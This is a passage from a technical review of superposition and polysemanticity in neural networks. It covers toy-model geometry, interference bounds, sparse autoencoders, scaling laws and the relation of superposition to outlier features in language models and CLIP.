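An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect recovery, and an $R^2$ of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Two overlapping features in a very wide layer can meet both conditions, but people usually mean the stronger claim that a layer holds more than $d$ features that meet them.

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores $h = x_1 - x_2$. A decoder that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ is right unless both features are active, in which case $h$ is 0 and both outputs are 0. Its $R^2$ is $1 - p/(1-p)$ for each feature, or about 0.95 when $p$ is 0.05. The best linear decoder has an $R^2$ of exactly 0.5, however rare the features are. Someone who used only linear decoders could wrongly conclude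 that the layer represents neither feature well.

### Three things it is easily confused with

Polysemanticity is a property of channels, and it can occur without superposition. Suppose a layer stores two features in two dimensions, along $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ and $(-0.71,\ 0.71)$. Both channels respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own channel without losing anything. This is not superposition, because the first condition of the definition fails. Superposition always produces polysemanticity, because if a layer stores more features than it has channels, at least two features must have a nonzero weight on the same channel.

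A distributed representation spreads one concept over many units. The idea is much older than the superposition hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1986 work by Hinton and colleagues. The rotated pair above is distributed because each feature uses both channels, and "striped" was also distributed in the four-channel shirt example. Neither case requires more features than dimensions.

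Counting the concepts that can be detected in a layer does not show whether it uses superposition either. A layer with one channel for an object's width and one for its height has directions for "wide", "tall", "large" and "elongated". That makes four concepts in two dimensions, but it isn't superposition, because the last two are combinations of the first two. In a toy model, researchers choose the features and know how they vary, but in a trained network they have to decide which concepts count as separate. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a unit seems to respond to several concepts, its inputs may simply share a word form. For example, a unit that fires for both river banks and savings banks may be responding to the word "bank".

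### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on invented data in which the features were known. Each of the $n$ features is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input to $d < n$ dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x + b).$$

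The loss is the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for how important each feature is:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The entry of $W^{\top}W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $w_i \cdot w_j$. The network therefore reads feature $i$ by projecting $h$ onto $w_i$, but the result also includes interference from every other feature $j$, equal to $w_i \cdot w_j$ times that feature's value. Rotating $h$ leaves all these products unchanged, so nothing in this model favours individual channels.

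The network had five dimensions to represent 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, it stored the five most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As features became sparser, it stored more of them, starting with less important ones, which it placed in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The more important features began to share dimensions only at higher sparsity. A version without the ReLU stored only the top five, regardless of sparsity.

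### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage's group found that when the network had to fit five equally important features into two dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time, the five feature directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart (cosine 0.309), and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart (cosine −0.809).

Suppose first that all directions have length one and there is no bias. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its reading is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.309, and those for the other two features are −0.809. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the strongest overlaps in the pentagon cause no error here, but the two false readings of 0.309 remain.

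A negative bias can remove those too, but it also lowers the correct reading, so the directions have to be longer. With a length of 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, the output is exactly 1 for feature 1 and exactly 0 for its neighbours. The table shows the outputs for features 1 to 5 in order, with every active feature set to 1.

| Active features | Readings before bias and ReLU, length 1 | Output without bias | Output with bias and longer directions |
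|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1.309, 1.309, 0, 0, 0 | 1.447, 1.447, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, 0, 0 | 0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0 |

The bias distorts weak features. With these settings, a feature at 0.5 comes out as 0.276, and anything below 0.309 disappears. But the bias halves the average squared error for a single active feature with a random value, from 0.064 to 0.032. Storing two features at right angles and dropping the other three would give an error of 0.2. Storing two opposite pairs and dropping the fifth feature would give 0.067, so without a bias the pentagon would be only slightly better than the two pairs. The trained networks used a milder version of the same correction, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

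Two active features cause serious errors. If they are neighbours, the network identifies them correctly but overstates both. If they are not neighbours, as with features 1 and 3, the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent, and after the bias is applied it is the only reading left. No decoder could fix this, because $w_1 + w_3 = 0.618\,w_2$, so the layer holds the same vector as it would if feature 2 were present alone at 0.618.

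This matters more when it happens often. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, only 2.3% of inputs contain more than one, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

### Why sparsity changes the best solution

Write $p = 1 - S$ for the probability that a feature is active. Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to the number of active features:

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{n} p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k} L_k,$$

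where $L_k$ is the total loss over inputs with exactly $k$ active features. When $p$ is small, inputs with one active feature contribute in proportion to $p$ and inputs with two in proportion to $p^2$. Dropping a feature costs something every time that feature is active, so the cost is proportional to $p$. Sharing a dimension costs little while only one feature is active, provided the ReLU and the bias can clear away the interference, so most of its cost is proportional to $p^2$. Halving $p$ halves the first cost and quarters the second. At some point sharing becomes the better choice.

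Without a ReLU this argument fails, because interference does damage even when a single feature is active. Making the features sparser then reduces both costs equally. For independent features with a mean of zero and a variance of one, the linear network's loss is

$$\sum_i \big(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\ne j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

The first sum rewards the network for representing features, and the second penalizes overlap between them. Keeping two features out of five gives a loss of 3. Arranging all five in a pentagon with directions of length one gives a loss of 7.5, and shortening the directions lowers it to 3 at best, the same as keeping two.

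With two features and one dimension we can work out the switching point. Suppose both features are either 0 or 1, the first has an importance of 1 and the second an importance of $I$. Dropping the less important one costs $p\min(1, I)$, and storing them in opposite directions costs $(1+I)p^2$. Sharing is therefore better when

$$p < \frac{\min(1,I)}{1+I}.$$

Equally important features should share if they are active less than half the time. If one is ten times as important as the other, they should share only if they are active less than about 9% of the time. (A network that guesses the average value of the dropped feature does a little better, and the threshold for equal features falls to a third.)

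Elhage's group trained networks with the second feature's importance ranging from 0.1 to 10 and activity from 100% to 1%. As the formula suggests, the best solution changed abruptly between leaving a feature out, having it share a dimension and giving it a dimension to itself. Each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the optimum jumps from one arrangement to another where their curves cross. The researchers compare this to a phase change in physics. Their calculation compared only a few candidate arrangements, however. In an exact calculation published as a comment on the paper, Tom McGrath found another regime for the version without a bias, in which dense and important features can point in the same direction.

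The pentagon also collapses suddenly as one of its five features becomes rarer. The other four first move into the rare feature's space, then form two opposite pairs, and the network drops the rare feature.

### Capacity and the least possible interference

A feature's share of a dimension can be measured by its capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes $j = i$. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. In an opposite pair each feature has 1/2, and in a pentagon each has 2/5. The capacities can never add up to more than $d$, and the pentagon uses its two dimensions fully, since $5 \times 2/5 = 2$.

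In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage's group found that capacities clustered at a few fractions, such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, each corresponding to a regular shape. They suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their model. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) proved that features in this toy model must form such evenly spread arrangements once they use up all the available capacity.

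In Scherlis and colleagues' (2022) account, as Shi and colleagues describe it, a network divides limited capacity among features by allocating it where it lowers the loss most. The most important features get a full dimension each, and the least important get none. Whether the features in between share dimensions depends on the kurtosis of each feature's values over the inputs. Sharing is optimal for an intermediate range of importance if the kurtosis is above 3, the Gaussian value, but if it is below 3, every feature gets either a full dimension or none. (The activation kurtosis used for outlier features is instead computed across the channels of a single vector.) Sparse features tend to have high kurtosis. For example, a feature that equals +1 or −1 with total probability $p$, and is otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of $1/p$, which exceeds 3 if the feature is active in fewer than a third of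 inputs.

This result holds for independent features and a particular quadratic loss, with no ReLU on the output to remove small errors. The geometry also depends on the model, since the ReLU model forms many small shapes while the quadratic model tends to form a single large block in which all the features overlap.

There is also a limit that no network can avoid. Let $n$ directions of length one share $d$ dimensions, with $n > d$, and put their dot products in the matrix $G = W^{\top}W$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when each is $n/d$, which gives $n^2/d$. That sum equals the sum of all squared entries of $G$. Subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal leaves

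$$\sum_{i\ne j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \ge \frac{n(n-d)}{d}.$$

For five unit vectors in two dimensions, the squared overlaps between different vectors sum to at least 7.5, counting each pair twice, and a regular pentagon reaches this minimum. With $n$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap of magnitude $\sqrt{(n-d)/(d(n-1))}$ or more, which is 0.61 here. The pentagon's worst pairs have an overlap of $-0.81$, but a ReLU can remove this interference because it is negative.

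The bound is low in large spaces. With 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap can be as low as 0.030, and with a million directions it can be as low as 0.032. The number of features active at once limits such a layer. If 20 other features are active at full strength and their overlaps have random signs, the interference on a reading is about 0.14. If 1,000 are active, it is about 1, as large as the signal.

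Results on decoders show the same dependence. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Garg and colleagues (2026) that, for one fixed linear decoder to recover every possible combination of $k$ active features, the width must grow almost as fast as $k^2$. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each vector can do this with a width roughly proportional to $k$. For both decoders, the required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored features.

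Interference might also make a network easier to attack, because small changes to many features can add up to a large false reading on one of them. When Elhage and colleagues limited such changes to a tenth of the average input's length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. They inferred that networks robust to deliberate attacks might have to store fewer features, though they were reluctant to apply this to real networks. The argument doesn't directly apply to robustness to distribution shift, the kind reported for CLIP, because that involves photographs nobody has optimized to fool the model.

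### Shared channels when there is plenty of room

In all these accounts, features share channels because there are too few for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that channels can become polysemantic even when there are enough for every feature. They present this as a second cause that can coexist with the first.

Their model is close to the toy model, but it has at least as many channels as features, no bias, and a penalty on the sum of absolute activations in the hidden layer. Exactly one feature is active in each input. During training, each weight of feature $i$ grows in proportion to its own size and shrinks by a constant amount $\lambda$ because of the penalty. Weights larger than

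$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2}$$

therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. As the feature's direction approaches length one, this threshold rises. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it is 0.1 when $\lVert w_i\rVert^2$ is 0.9 and 0.5 when $\lVert w_i\rVert^2$ is 0.98. In the end only one weight survives, usually the one that happened to be largest at the start.

Two features have the same winning channel with probability $1/d$. Half the time their weights have the same sign, and interference drives one of them away. When the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference, so nothing pushes the features apart. Since there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, the expected number of shared channels is about $n^2/4d$, which is 64 for 256 features in 256 channels and four for 256 features in 4,096 channels. Experiments over this range agreed fairly well with the formula. Noise in the hidden layer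 can also preserve these accidental overlaps.

The features in a pair like this overlap, and a decoder can recover both, so the pair meets the two conditions of the formal definition. But the layer stores no more features than it has dimensions, and it gains nothing from the overlap. Finding polysemantic channels in a network, however many, therefore doesn't show whether the network had too few dimensions for its features.

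The rate of accidents probably depends heavily on the rule that only one feature is active at a time. If two features sometimes occurred together, sharing would hurt performance, and training would tend to separate them. The two origins should also produce different patterns. Accidental pairs should change with the random seed and become rarer as the layer widens, whereas in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, correlations between features strongly influence which ones share. Lecomte and colleagues called for research on how much performance a network would lose by avoiding polysemanticity, which would help show how common each origin is.

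### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent. An image with fur in it, for example, is likely to have ears and eyes. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to store correlated features at right angles, where they did not interfere with each other. When there were too few dimensions for that, the networks placed the features close together, and with fewer still, they merged them. For two features $a$ and $b$ that always appear together, a network may store only $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and discard the difference. Features that never appear together tended to end up in opposite directions, where sharing a dimension is harmless.

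Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which overlap between correlated features helps. If fur usually comes with ears, a reading of "ears" that picks up some "fur" is more often right than wrong. According to Shi and colleagues, models with a narrow layer or with weight decay produced clusters and rings of features that resemble structures reported in language models. Ivanov and colleagues make a related distinction between two kinds of overlap. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might share dimensions only because they seldom appear together, while the days of the week might share a plane because their cyclic order is useful to represent. The lower bound on interference counts both kinds as harmful, which is wrong for the second.

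Polysemanticity may also depend on how often two features are active together, rather than on their correlation. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes it to this joint activity, regardless of correlation. Two independent features that are each active in 90% of inputs have zero correlation, yet both are active in 81% of inputs. Features that are active only in the same 1% of inputs are rarely active together, despite being perfectly correlated. The result concerns sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break activation vectors down into features, so it may not describe the networks under study.

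### Storing features and computing with them

The toy model only has to return its input, but Elhage's group also trained networks to output the absolute value of each of 100 features that could be positive or negative. The direct method takes two ReLU units per feature, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but the networks had only 40 units. With sufficiently sparse inputs, they again handled more features than they had units. In one recurring pattern, a unit gave one feature a large weight and another a small one, so only one of the two received much interference. A second unit suppressed the resulting false output.

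A network needs many more dimensions to compute features than to store them. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues review, considered networks that take yes-or-no features and report whether particular pairs are both active. A layer can store $N$ such outputs in a number of dimensions proportional to $\log N$, as long as few are active at once. If some setting of the weights must be able to produce the $N$ outputs in any chosen order, the weights have to hold about $N\log_2 N$ bits, because there are $N!$ orders. A network with a fixed number of layers, $d$ units in each and a fixed precision per weight holds a number of bits proportional to $d^2$, so the width must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{N\log N}$. Doubling the width squares the number of features a layer can store, but only about quadruples the number of outputs it can be set to compute. This limit applies to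 a network that must be able to produce every order, and a single fixed function may need less width.

A feature can also be readable from a layer without the network computing it for a purpose. Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed that a suitable layer with random weights already makes it possible to read, approximately, whether any two features are both active. Thousands of such combinations detected in a trained network may therefore have been readable before training.

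It is less certain whether ordinary training finds ways to compute in superposition. Shi and colleagues trace a dispute over networks with 50 units that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that their network outperformed one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which they took as a sign of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had slightly mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

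Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the clean task and varied the loss. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With the error raised to powers between 2.5 and 8, which punish large errors more, it spread the error almost evenly over all 100 features. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven of the 50 units, and each unit handled 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto the units of another, the strongest output moved with it, which is good evidence that the network used this shared code.

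Training with squared error was therefore enough to make a network store features in superposition, but not to make it compute this function for more features than it had units. Language models and CLIP train on a different loss from either of these, the negative logarithm of a probability. It also penalizes confident mistakes severely, but nobody in this dispute tested it.

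## Superposition in pretrained models and its relation to outlier features

Superposition is harder to demonstrate in a pretrained model than in a toy network, because nobody has a list of the model's features.

One argument for superposition is based on the number of outputs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that the image classifier ResNet-18 reads 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B reads more than 128,000 token scores from 4,096. The directions for these outputs have to overlap. But this is the easiest kind of superposition, because only one class or one next token is correct at a time. Even two dimensions would be enough in principle, because if 1,000 directions are spaced evenly around a circle, a vector along one of them projects more strongly onto that direction than onto any other. Any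 classifier with more classes than dimensions has overlapping outputs like this, with or without large-scale pretraining, and we can't infer anything about the concepts in earlier layers from the number of outputs.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate two-layer network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few directions at a time. For an activation vector $h$, its encoder computes feature activations $f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_i\cdot h + b_i)$, usually for many more features than the layer has channels. Its decoder then adds up a direction $v_i$ for each active feature:

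$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, v_i.$$

Training minimizes $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(h)\lVert v_i\rVert$. The second term pushes most activations $f_i(h)$ to zero. If a model's vectors are sums of a few sparse features, the $v_i$ should approximate the directions of those features.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production language model from Anthropic. They trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were. One of these responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder's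 training data contained only text. Changing the activations of such features could also steer the model's behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders also work on image encoders. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained them on the patch vectors in the last layer of three CLIP Vision Transformers, with 32 times as many features as channels and about 30 features active per patch. They shifted each image's crop by one patch and measured how far each feature's activation pattern moved relative to the content. They then removed the stable or the unstable features and tested the encoder on classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Stable features mainly carried local detail, while unstable ones carried information about the whole scene.

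These results fit superposition, but recovering many interpretable features does not prove it. The researchers choose the number of features in the autoencoder, and the loss rewards any sparse description of the vectors. Suppose a layer with two channels stores only the time of day, as the position of a clock hand of length one. An autoencoder with 12 features, one active at a time, can give each hour its own direction. It explains about 98% of the variance, and every feature has a clear meaning, such as "around three o'clock". The autoencoder has six times as many features as the layer has channels, but the layer stores a single quantity that fits in two dimensions without superposition.

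The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the same feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. They conclude that the learned features are a useful way to break down the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Autoencoders with the penalty shown above were more stable across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of active features.

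High scores on the usual tests also don't establish that a model uses the features an autoencoder finds. These tests often measure how well a description in words predicts when a feature is active, or how an edit along its direction changes the output. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values and still got scores close to those of fully trained autoencoders on several such tests. Showing that a model uses a feature requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. Templeton's group did this successfully for selected features, which is good evidence for those directions but does not establish that the model uses more independent features than it has channels.

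### Superposition and the loss of larger models

If pretrained models use superposition, a wider model should have less interference and therefore a lower loss. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, worked out how much lower in a version of the toy model. Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$ and, when active, takes a random value between 0 and 2. They fixed the number of features at 1,000 or 10,240 and varied the width $d$.

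They controlled superposition independently of the data by changing the weight decay. In the weak regime, with a coefficient of 0.1, the directions of rare features shrink to nearly zero, so the network represents few more features than it has dimensions. In the strong regime, with a coefficient of −1, their modified optimizer pulls every direction towards length one, so rare features keep a direction too.

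In the weak regime, most of the loss comes from features that the network drops. If it represents only the $k$ most frequent features, the loss is about

$$L \approx \tfrac{4}{3}\sum_{i>k} p_i,$$

where 4/3 is the average square of an active value. The benefit of extra width then depends on how common the dropped features are. If each dimension holds one feature and $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls as $d^{-(\alpha-1)}$. For $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 13%.

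In the strong regime, the network drops almost no features, and the loss comes from interference between them. When many unit vectors share $d$ dimensions, their average squared overlap can't be much below $1/d$, so doubling the width can roughly halve the interference. The measured loss fell as $d^{-1.01}$ when feature frequencies declined exponentially with rank, as $d^{-1.0}$ when they followed a power law, and as $d^{-0.89}$ when they declined linearly. The loss departed from this near-inverse relationship only when frequencies were very uneven. Above $\alpha = 1.5$, it fell faster than $1/d$, probably because most of it then came from the crowded directions of rare features.

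Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and its row in the output head, the matrix that produces the token scores, as its direction. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/d$. They then fitted the loss with

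$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\beta}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is the part that doesn't depend on model size, and found $\beta = 0.91 \pm 0.04$. From the published scaling law for the Chinchilla models they derived $0.88 \pm 0.06$. Both values are close to the 1 that the strong regime predicts.

The overlap measurement can hardly distinguish a learned arrangement from a random one, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/d$. For 50,000 tokens in 1,000 dimensions, the lowest possible average is 0.00098, compared with 0.00100 for random directions. The measurement does rule out a head that crowds most tokens into a few directions.

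The exponent is better evidence, though wider models in these families are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the part of the loss that depends on depth to fall at a similar rate. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied depth and width at fixed parameter budgets across 152 small language model configurations. The best model's depth grew roughly as the 0.46th power of the budget, so its width grew only as about the 0.27th power. If interference were the only source of loss, the widest model would always have been best. The paper's "gradient superposition" measures how strongly the output responds to changes in the input and does not count features.

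Liu's group did not study why language models would be in the strong regime. They suggest that the training loss might favour it, since giving a rare token a direction that overlaps negatively with others helps keep its score low when that token is the wrong prediction. They also point out that about $d^2/2$ directions can keep their overlaps small and equal, which is enough for 50,000 tokens once $d$ exceeds about 316. But the evidence from output heads concerns only tokens, the model's outputs. It does not show how many concepts share directions in the middle layers, where Templeton's group looked for them.

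### How features develop during pretraining

*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) followed features through training by fitting a separate sparse autoencoder to each of six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, from step 10 to step 988,240. Tracking a single feature this way is difficult because separately trained autoencoders learn partly different features. A crosscoder instead fits one dictionary to all checkpoints at once. Each input has a single set of feature activations, but every checkpoint $t$ has its own decoder:

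$$\hat h^{(t)} = b^{(t)} + \sum_i f_i\, v_i^{(t)}.$$

If a feature doesn't exist at checkpoint $t$, the sparsity penalty shrinks its vector $v_i^{(t)}$ to nearly zero, so the vector's length shows how the feature grows and fades across checkpoints.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed at step 0 and later faded, while most others began to form around step 1,000. Many directions also turned by nearly 90 degrees at that point. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 features, more complex ones tended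 to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

Features were found even at step 0, before the network had learned anything, which is another reason for caution about long feature lists. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) focused on features that affect a task. It estimated how much removing each feature would hurt subject–verb agreement in versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about 1 billion parameters. In Pythia, a feature that mattered early in training detected the word ending "-ists", while a later one detected plural nouns for people in general. Agreement accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, or roughly between steps 64 and 2,000.

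The output head changes during the same period. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one sparse dictionary to the head's rows at 32 checkpoints and found that the rows reorganized most between about steps 512 and 1,600 in three sizes of Pythia. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scored "is" above "are", but applying the final model's head to the same activation vector reversed the order. A model can therefore represent a concept before its head can use it, so examining the head alone can miss features in earlier layers.

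Outlier features also form early. Pythia-410m's three largest channels were in place by about step 4,000, and McClendon and colleagues found that the ratio of the largest channel to the median had largely settled by step 10,000. The gap between the leading channels and the rest kept growing until the end of training. Similar timing is weak evidence for a common cause, because many things change quickly at the start of training, including the learning rate. None of these studies tracked outliers and superposition in the same run. The crosscoders also had a fixed number of features, so they could show which features appeared and disappeared but not whether superposition increased.

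### Whether outliers and superposition have one cause

The two phenomena differ in most respects:

| | Outlier features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| What is involved | A few channels | More directions than there are channels |
| Use | Nearly all inputs | Each direction on few inputs |
| Effect of a random rotation | The large channel disappears | The overlaps stay the same |
| Main explanations | Attention, normalization and the optimizer | Sparse features and too few dimensions |

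Rotating a layer's activations removes outliers but doesn't change how much feature directions overlap. Whatever concentrates a large value on one channel therefore can't also explain why the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A common cause of outliers and superposition would have to explain why activations become large along some direction for nearly all inputs, whether or not that direction lies along a channel.

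The theory of superposition gives no reason to expect this. In the toy model, important features that are active most of the time tend to get a dimension to themselves. A nearly constant activation hardly counts as a feature, since it has almost no variation for a decoder to recover. Outliers also leave plenty of room for other features. If four of 4,096 channels held only outliers, the lowest possible average squared overlap among a large number of other features would rise by only about 0.1%.

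#### Uneven token frequencies

Uneven token frequencies in text could cause both outlier features and superposition. Common tokens might drive outlier features while rare ones drive superposition. Liu and colleagues found that a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If the relationship were exact and the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, the ten most common would make up about 26% of the text, and the 40,000 rarest would make up 14%.

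The first half of this idea has some support. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) links outlier channels in the last layer of language models to predicting frequent tokens. It also describes Puccetti's finding that outliers in hidden layers grow with the frequency of the input token, though less so in later layers. However, the two studies differ on what the outliers do. In Puccetti's study, removing them made BERT predict frequent tokens more often, the opposite of the newer result.

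Templeton and colleagues found that how often a concept occurs is systematically related to how large a dictionary must be to contain a feature for it. But in the toy model, rare features make superposition more likely, while large differences in importance make it less likely. Liu's group varied the frequencies without measuring outliers, and the studies of frequency and outliers did not measure superposition, so no experiment here connects superposition to outliers.

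Vemula found that encouraging another kind of sparsity, by penalizing additions to his models' answer stream, strengthened the outlier there. This penalty acts on the network's updates, whereas the sparsity that favours superposition is a property of the data. He also did not measure superposition.

#### Weight decay

Researchers have used weight decay to control both phenomena. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, stronger decay leaves fewer features represented, and in the language models of McClendon and colleagues, it lowers the peak of the massive activation. The mechanisms look different, though, so the two phenomena may not share a cause. In the toy model, decay removes a rare feature when representing it reduces the loss too little to counteract the decay. In the language models, Adam amplifies the small, steady gradients that maintain the large channels.

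The comparison also depends on how one measures outliers. In McClendon's experiments at a constant learning rate, decay shrank the median channel but did not clearly shrink the massive activation, so the outlier became larger relative to the median channel.

The toy result also does not carry over directly to pretraining. Liu's group used negative weight decay to produce strong superposition, but they believe language models reach the strong regime without it. If they are right, ordinary weight decay does not prevent superposition in large models. Neither group measured superposition and outlier features in the same runs. McClendon and colleagues took most of their measurements at the sink token, which carries little content, so the shrinking channels there are a poor guide to how much room features have at other tokens.

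#### Adam's preference for channels

Adam can explain why large values line up with channels, but superposition doesn't depend on that alignment. Adam could still influence how many features a network stores, since it changes how quickly the network learns rare features. That effect would be separate from the alignment with channels.

There is indirect evidence that a model can lose its outliers without losing much superposition. Park and colleagues' outlier-free model had slightly lower perplexity than the model trained with Adam. If interference accounts for much of the loss, as Liu and colleagues argue, the outlier-free model probably stored its features about as well as the Adam model. But Park's group did not measure superposition in either model. Liu's group trained all its toy networks with a version of AdamW and did not report whether any channel was an outlier.

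#### Dense features in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer a more direct comparison because some of their features are not sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined features active on more than 10% of tokens in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Many formed pairs with nearly opposite directions. This is expected because a feature's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two features to represent a direction that has a value of 5 on one token and −5 on another. Counting both would make the layer appear to hold an extra concept.

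The number of dense features stabilized early in the autoencoder's training, which suggests that these features reflect something lasting in the residual stream. A residual sink could produce them if its value varies across inputs, whereas a constant sink could be absorbed into the decoder's bias $b$. But a direction that is active on many tokens is not necessarily an outlier feature, because it could have an ordinary size or be spread over many channels. To establish a link, researchers would have to compare the dense directions with the largest channels in the same layer. A close match would show that autoencoders represent outliers with dense features, but it would not show that outliers and superposition have the same cause.

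Ro and colleagues come closest to measuring both phenomena together, since they examined high-norm tokens and sparse autoencoder features in the same CLIP encoders. In the smallest encoder, when they shifted the crop by one patch, attention to the high-norm tokens moved about twice as far as attention to the other patches. The positions of these tokens thus depended on the surrounding picture as well as on the patch itself. But a high-norm token need not contain an outlier channel, and they did not vary anything in the encoders' training that could have caused either phenomenon.

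Outliers can also distort the measurements researchers use to study features. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that, in the middle layers of models with massive activations, one or two directions were enough to explain 50% to 90% of the variance, while models whose activations grew gradually needed hundreds. If one token in a 2,048-token text had activations of 2,557 and −1,507 in LLaMA2-7B, and every other value had a size of 0.2, that token would account for about 96% of the total squared length. An autoencoder could then explain most of the variance while reconstructing ordinary tokens badly. To compare superposition in models with and without outliers, researchers would first have to exclude such tokens or put all the vectors on the same scale.

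## Outlier features and concept counts in CLIP

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues looked for outlier features and counted concepts in the same image encoders. The 2023 version of their study, *Robust multimodal models have outlier features and encode more concepts*, presented outlier features and a larger number of concepts as signatures of robustness. For the 2024 version, *Interpreting CLIP*, they added models and stricter controls, weakened the claim about outliers and withdrew the one about concepts.

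### The models and their controls

In the 2024 version, Crabbé and colleagues compared 39 models. Sixteen are CLIP image encoders from OpenCLIP, a public collection, used as zero-shot classifiers. Their five architectures are ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and the Vision Transformers ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. B and L stand for base and large, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. The six pretraining datasets are OpenAI's unreleased collection of 400 million image-text pairs, YFCC-15M, CC-12M, LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp. Not every architecture was available with every dataset.

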